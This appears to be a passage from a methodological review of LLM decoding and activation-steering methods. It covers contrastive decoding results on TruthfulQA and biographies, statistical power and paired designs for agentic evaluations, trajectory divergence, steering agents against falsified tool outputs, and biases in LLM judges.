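An earlier layer is only an indirect guide to what a model gets wrong. Induced contrast instead trains a second copy of the model to make factual errors, then subtracts its logits from the original's. In *DHI*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train this copy to avoid the correct words where a sentence gives the answer and to write normally elsewhere.

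Several methods were tested on Llama 2 7B Chat. On TruthfulQA, DHI raised top-choice accuracy from 37.6% to 41.9% and the probability on true answers from 54.6% to 72.6%. DoLa lowered top-choice accuracy to 33.0% but raised the probability on true answers to 60.8%. In the longer test, the model was asked for biographies and scored on how often it wrote one, how many claims it made and how many were true. The last two columns below are approximate because they multiply these averages.

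| Method | Biographies written | Claims in each | Precision | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 37.5% | 45.7 | 63.8% | 29 | 17 |
| DoLa | 40.7% | 48.7 | 61.3% | 30 | 19 |
| 13B model contrasted with 7B | 74.2% | 39.8 | 53.5% | 21 | 19 |
| Earlier induced contrast (ICD) | 36.1% | 46.6 | 66.3% | 31 | 16 |
| DHI | 41.2% | 49.9 | 68.1% | 34 | 16 |

DHI also improved longer text. It added about five true claims to each biography without adding false ones, and the model wrote slightly more biographies. DoLa added more false claims than true ones.

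The 13B model has the lowest precision in the table, but it attempted about twice as many biographies, probably including those of less famous people. For every 100 requests, it produced roughly 1,600 true claims and 1,400 false ones, compared with about 1,100 and 600 for greedy decoding. A developer can't determine from precision alone which of these a user would prefer.

Guo and colleagues changed the intervention between the short test and the long one. They trained the error-prone copy on question-and-answer data for TruthfulQA and on 3,500 falsified biographies for the biography test, and they also changed the strength of the contrast. The results show that the method works at both lengths if a developer has suitable data for each.

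### Tool-using agents

Tests of these methods in tool-using agents are hard to find. An arXiv search for papers from 2025 onwards on contrastive decoding and tool use by agents returned passages from nine papers, none of which reported such a test. Such tests may still exist, and a lack of them wouldn't be evidence that the methods fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), one of the nine, describes contrasting a strong model with a weak one as a way to reduce repetition and improve factuality.

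The nearest evidence comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who asked models to recommend software packages for programming tasks and checked whether the packages existed. The decoding method ActLCD lowered the rate of invented packages by up to 9.2 percentage points. A coding agent would need to choose packages that exist before installing anything, but the test ended with the recommendation.

A test of DoLa with agents should count wrong arguments separately from malformed tool calls. The brackets and field names of a call are often nearly certain, so DoLa's filter would usually leave them unchanged. DoLa is more likely to introduce errors in file names and customer numbers, because the model has to copy them from earlier text and several may be plausible.

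## What long and agentic tests can and cannot measure

When a long test finds no clear effect, either the intervention failed or the test couldn't have detected a useful effect. To tell which, a researcher has to decide the smallest effect that would be useful and work out the smallest effect the test can detect. If the whole confidence interval lies below the smallest useful effect, the intervention has failed that test. If the interval contains both zero and a useful effect, the test is inconclusive.

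*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a procedure by Kaplan that makes this judgement easier. The researcher fixes the smallest meaningful effect in advance, then checks that the test shows no difference between two samples from the same unchanged model and that it detects a change already known to matter. If the test misses the known change, its failure to detect a new one is little evidence that the new change had no effect.

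### How many tasks a test needs

In the 600 tool-using conversations of Cai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B succeeded 8.33% of the time without steering and 10.50% with the best steering method. If the runs are independent, the gap divided by its standard error is

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = 0.0217 / 0.0168 ≈ 1.3

By the usual 5% standard, z has to exceed 1.96. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −1.1 to 5.5 percentage points, so the test rules out a gain of ten points but not a gain of five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, the researchers would need

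n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 2,800

tasks with steering and as many without. With 600, they could expect to detect only a rise to about 13.3%.

Prompting nearly doubled the follow-up score in the shorter test but raised success in the same conversations by only 1.2 points. Since the longer test barely detects a prompt known to work, it can't show that steering is useless.

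The calculation changes if both versions of the model attempt the same tasks. The researchers can then ignore every task on which the two runs agree. If b is the number of tasks that only the steered run completes, and c the number that only the unsteered run completes,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Qwen's totals of 63 and 50 fix b − c at 13, but not b + c.

| Only steered run succeeds | Only unsteered run succeeds | Both succeed | z |
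|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 49 | 3.4 |
| 28 | 15 | 35 | 2.0 |
| 58 | 45 | 5 | 1.3 |

The last row is roughly what independent runs would give. The same two success rates could therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how often the outcomes differ.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing results by question whenever two models answer the same questions, because it requires nothing extra and the same questions tend to be hard for both models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, studied more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing roughly halved the variance of the difference on many benchmarks. Halving the variance would reduce the 2,800 tasks to about 1,400, each attempted with and without steering. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can simulate this calculation for different amounts of shared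 difficulty.

Repeating each task also helps, up to a point. The variance of an average score has one part that comes from the choice of tasks and another that comes from the model's varying answers to the same task:

variance = (task part + answer part / K) / n

where K is the number of attempts at each of n tasks. In Miller's example, with difficulty spread evenly from impossible to trivial, the answer part is twice the task part. Four attempts per task then halve the variance, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of tasks would also halve it, with half as many runs, so repetition makes most sense when new tasks are scarce. Wang found that in paired comparisons the answer part is usually the larger one. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduced the gap needed for significance from 11 points to between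 2 and 4.

Repeated measurements of one task don't count as new tasks. In the 20-turn steering test, the last three turns supplied 90 replies from 30 conversations. If replies within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, those 90 carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. Miller found that ignoring this grouping can make a standard error three times too small. According to Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument*, the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

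### What a near-zero baseline hides

When a model rarely completes a task, an intervention can work perfectly and still barely change the success rate. Suppose a model makes the right decision about calling a tool half the time, and can complete the rest of the task only 1% of the time. Perfect steering of the decision would raise its overall success rate from 0.5% to 1%, or from three successes to six in 600 tasks. Cai and colleagues saw a change of about this size in Gemma, and it could easily be chance.

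Harm is just as hard to detect. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 0.5% to 0.25%, which would mean steering had ruined half of the successful runs, takes about 9,400 tasks with steering and the same number without. A finding of "no significant loss" in such a test therefore gives a developer almost no information about safety. Scoring the steered decision separately would help with the first problem, and using tasks that the unsteered model completes reasonably often would help with both.

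### Diverging trajectories

Agent runs also vary without any intervention. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 real software problems. They used three models, two programs for running them and two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. With identical settings, the best and worst of the ten overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At the typical amount of variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine full runs of the benchmark per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Those figures treat the 500 problems as fixed. Wang points out that variation between runs on the same problems doesn't show how the result would change with different problems.

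The problem also occurs outside coding. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines methods that repeatedly revise the program surrounding an agent. Half of the improvements reported in nine papers on such methods were 3.4 points or less. Detecting an improvement of that size takes between 5 and 23 independent runs per method, depending on the benchmark.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced the variation to very early differences. The median pair of runs split within the first 1% of the trajectory. For one model, DeepSWE, the typical split came at the fifth token. Setting the temperature to zero (greedy decoding) only delayed the split to the 56th token, because small numerical differences in the computation can still change which token ranks highest. Zero temperature didn't make the scores more stable, and with one of the two programs it lowered DeepSWE's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

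A single different word can lead an agentic run to a different outcome. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero shared their first 93 tokens of reasoning about a web-development library, then one continued with "search" and the other with "check". The "search" run looked in a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place. The "check" run searched the whole directory, read the code more carefully and solved the problem. If the "check" run had been steered, it would have been easy to credit the steering vector for its success.

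Such chance reversals are common. With the other program, DeepSWE solved 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. It therefore had mixed results on about 37% of the problems without any change to the model. Comparing one steered run with one unsteered run of such a problem reveals very little about the effect of steering.

Divergence also makes later steps hard to compare. Suppose steering makes an agent ask for a missing file name at its third step. At the fourth step, the steered agent knows the name and has no reason to ask, while the unsteered agent still lacks it. A tester who counts questions at the fourth step could conclude that the effect of steering had reversed, even if it was working as intended. Comparing whole outcomes avoids this mistake but doesn't show which step made the difference.

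### Restarting a run from every step

*From Uncertainty to Action* describes a way to compare interventions from the same situation. Its researchers recorded an agent's full run on a task. They then replayed the run up to step t, inserted a message, and let the agent continue to the end. The effect of message type m at that step is

Δ(m, t) = score with the message inserted after step t − score of the original run

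They did this at every step except the last, with four types of message. These contained the agent's own reflection on its progress, a critic's check of the work so far, a next action chosen by a stronger model, or advice based on earlier failures. The researchers call this steering, but it changes the agent's context, not its activations. They tested two agents, one built on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model and the other on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, in simulated phone apps, household tasks and online shopping.

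The method produced about 82,000 continuations of 1,864 runs. Measures of the model's uncertainty predicted which runs in the app tasks would fail, with an AUROC of up to 0.73. They were much worse at identifying the step where a message would help. Within a failed run, the best single measure had a typical rank correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of the advice based on earlier failures. The best place to intervene also depended on the type of message and was usually not where the mistake occurred. In the app tasks, the first step a judge considered wrong tended to come in the last third of a recoverable run, while messages helped most in the middle.

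The messages could also do harm. Every type lowered the average score when it was inserted at a random step of a successful app run, with drops of up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that loss may not come from the messages, because a run that has already succeeded can't improve, and restarting it may produce a failure even without a message.

The researchers therefore also restarted runs without inserting anything. They used this control to check a monitor they had trained to choose when and where to intervene. When the monitor could rewind finished household tasks, it raised Gemma's success rate from 74.5% to 85.2%. After subtracting the effect of the restart, 5.0 of those 10.7 points remained for Gemma, and 17.3 of 25.9 remained for Qwen. Without the control, the researchers would have attributed gains from a second attempt to the inserted messages.

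The method takes a lot of computation. The 82,000 continuations amount to 44 per run, or four messages at each of about 11 steps. For a run of N steps, restarting from every step but the last takes about

N(N − 1)/2

further agent steps for each intervention, if the continuations are about as long as the original. A 12-step run needs 66 steps per intervention, and with four interventions the total is 22 times the original run. For a 100-step run, a single intervention already takes almost 50 times the original. The environment must also allow exact restarts, which simulated apps do and real customers don't.

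Researchers could test a steering vector in the same way by turning it on at step t and comparing the continuation with one that uses no vector and one that uses a random vector. Testing a few randomly chosen steps per run would limit the compute needed. This would measure the effect of turning the vector on at that point in an ordinary run, but not the effect of steering from the beginning, because the agent would then have reached a different situation by step t.

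### Assigned steering and received steering

Some runs in a steered group may never be steered. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* tested whether steering could stop agents from passing on false results from an arithmetic program, whose output the researchers had secretly changed. They built each steering vector from 200 problems, subtracting the activations after correct results from those after false ones, and tested it on another 100.

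The table gives the outcomes for GPT-OSS-20B on the 100 test problems. A few runs ended with some other wrong answer. The last column comes from separate runs in which the tool returned correct results.

| Steering strength | Repeated the false result | Correct answer | No usable answer | Correct answer with an honest tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 28 | 23 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 42 | 29 | 27 | 99 |
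| 0.5 | 39 | 28 | 31 | 96 |
| 1 | 31 | 27 | 41 | 87 |

Steering began only with the first tool result, which 23 of the 100 runs in each condition never received. At full strength, the number of agents repeating the false result fell by 15. That is the effect of assigning steering to 100 runs. If the unsteered runs didn't change, the average effect on the 77 runs that received it was

15 / 0.77 ≈ 19.5 percentage points

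Both figures are useful. A developer deciding whether to install the intervention needs the effect of assigning it, because deployed agents will also sometimes skip the tool, while a researcher asking whether the vector works needs the effect of receiving it. Unsteered runs also dilute the measured effect. When only 77% of runs receive steering, detecting the same underlying effect takes about 1.7 times as many tasks (1/0.77²) as if every run did.

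The division is valid here because steering starts after the first tool result, so it can't affect whether the agent gets one. If steering had been active from the start, it might have made the agent skip the tool on easy problems. The runs that still used the tool would then involve harder problems on average, and comparing them with unsteered tool-using runs would make steering look harmful even if it changed nothing else.

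### Runs that break

The same results show why it matters how testers treat unusable outputs. At full strength, steering seems mainly to have replaced wrong answers with unusable ones. 15 fewer GPT-OSS runs repeated the false result, but 18 more gave no usable answer, and the number of correct answers didn't rise.

The researchers counted the failed runs in the total. Had they dropped them, accuracy would have appeared to rise from 36% (28 of 77) to 46% (27 of 59), even though steering produced one fewer correct answer. Raj's comparisons of steered prose left out replies that never ended, so they carry the same risk on a smaller scale.

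Even with every run counted, measuring only the targeted behaviour can mislead. Steering at full strength reduced how often Qwen3-30B repeated the false result from 58% of runs to 3%, but correct answers also fell from 23% to 2%, and accuracy with a tool that returned correct results fell from 100% to 10%. At a quarter of that strength, the intervention seemed to work. Repetition fell to 45%, correct answers rose to 29%, and accuracy with a tool that returned correct results stayed at 100%. However, the gain of six correct answers in 100 is too small to rule out chance.

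### Counting tool calls instead of judging behaviour

A broken run can also count as a success because of the way a test defines the behaviour. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tried to control five traits in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. Yap ran 50 scenarios without steering and under each of 35 steering conditions, then inferred the traits from simple counts:

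| Trait | What Yap counted |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether the agent asked the user nothing |
| Tool eagerness | Tool calls other than questions to the user |
| Persistence | Number of turns |
| Risk-taking | Share of calls that ran code or wrote files |
| Deference | Whether the agent asked the user anything |

All five vectors raised measured autonomy and lowered measured deference. Yap concludes that they mostly control one tendency, to act independently or to defer to the user, rather than five separate traits.

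Part of that pattern follows from the definitions. Autonomy and deference are opposites in this scheme, so any change in one produces the opposite change in the other. An agent that makes no tool calls asks no questions, so it counts as autonomous. Agents made no tool calls in 38% of scenarios without steering, and in all of them with the autonomy vector at a strength of 5. The model therefore received a perfect autonomy score when it had stopped working as an agent.

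Collapse may explain the largest effects in the study. Yap reports effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. At a strength of 2, the persistence and risk-taking vectors each raised autonomy by 1.29, compared with 0.94 for the autonomy vector. But Yap found that these two vectors mostly suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions.

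The deference vector may have worked as intended even though adding it lowered measured deference. The examples used to build the vector defined deference as following instructions literally and not challenging the user. An agent that behaves this way might well ask fewer questions, which the test would count as less deference.

Yap acknowledges that the autonomy and deference measures are linked, and argues that the tool and risk measures show the same pattern independently. Those two measures are counted separately, but both come from the same tool calls. The evidence for the autonomy vector is better. At a strength of 2, questions fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario, other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10, and fewer runs had no tool calls. The agent did act more and ask less, but these counts can't show whether its actions were sensible or whether it should have asked.

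Yap also tested applying the autonomy vector only while the model was writing, and not while it processed the prompt. The effect on other tool calls was 0.02, compared with 1.01 when steering covered both. Yap describes the 0.02 as zero effect, but with 50 scenarios per condition, the 95% interval is roughly −0.4 to 0.4. Steering the written tokens alone is therefore much weaker than steering both, though it may still have a modest effect.

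### Judging long text

Counts can't measure honesty or the quality of a report, so researchers usually use judge models for these. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted the outputs in six datasets by length and found no general decline in judges' accuracy as outputs got longer. On one dataset, some judges were more accurate on the longer outputs. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a judge correctly judged 92% of individual facts in short answers and 94% in long ones. However, splitting a long answer into facts makes it easier to judge, and this wouldn't work for tone or coherence.

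Accuracy also depends on what the judge has to decide. The judge in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* agreed with people on 98.5% of 200 short final answers. It agreed on 94.4% of 126 document summaries, where it had to find a claim and decide whether the summary asserted it. The 94.4% covers only summaries on which at least two human raters agreed, so it probably leaves out some of the hardest ones.

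Running a judge twice is no substitute for this kind of check, because a judge can give the same reply the same score every time and still differ systematically from human raters (*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, 2026).

The evidence on length bias is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost none in 21 judges on a common set of chatbot questions, but warns against generalising beyond its one scoring method. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from quality by padding answers without improving them. Three of the four judges preferred the padded versions (bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference). The fourth, a Claude model, slightly preferred the shorter versions (−0.12). All four usually recognised when a shorter answer had left something out.

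Steering often changes the length of replies. Cache steering, for instance, made replies to reasoning questions at least 40% longer on average. If a judge gives longer replies higher ratings, part of the measured gain from steering may come from the added length. One way to check is to pad some unsteered replies and see whether their ratings rise. This is safer than comparing only steered and unsteered replies of similar length, because steering affects which replies end up in that comparison.

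Errors that are equally common with and without steering mostly make an effect look smaller. If a judge detects a behaviour 90% of the time when it is present and wrongly reports it 10% of the time when it is absent, the measured difference is

(0.90 − 0.10) · true difference

If the judge's error rates are the same in both groups, a true gain of ten points can appear as eight, and the test then needs about 1.6 times as many replies to detect it. Error rates that differ between the groups are more serious. Suppose no reply shows the behaviour, but the judge wrongly reports it in 10% of unsteered replies and 15% of steered ones, perhaps because the steered ones are longer or partly incoherent. The test will show a false five-point effect, and adding replies will only make it look more certain. To catch this, the human check has to include steered replies with the same steering strength and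 length as those in the test. The people who checked Gao and colleagues' judges did rate steered replies, but only ones of up to 100 tokens.
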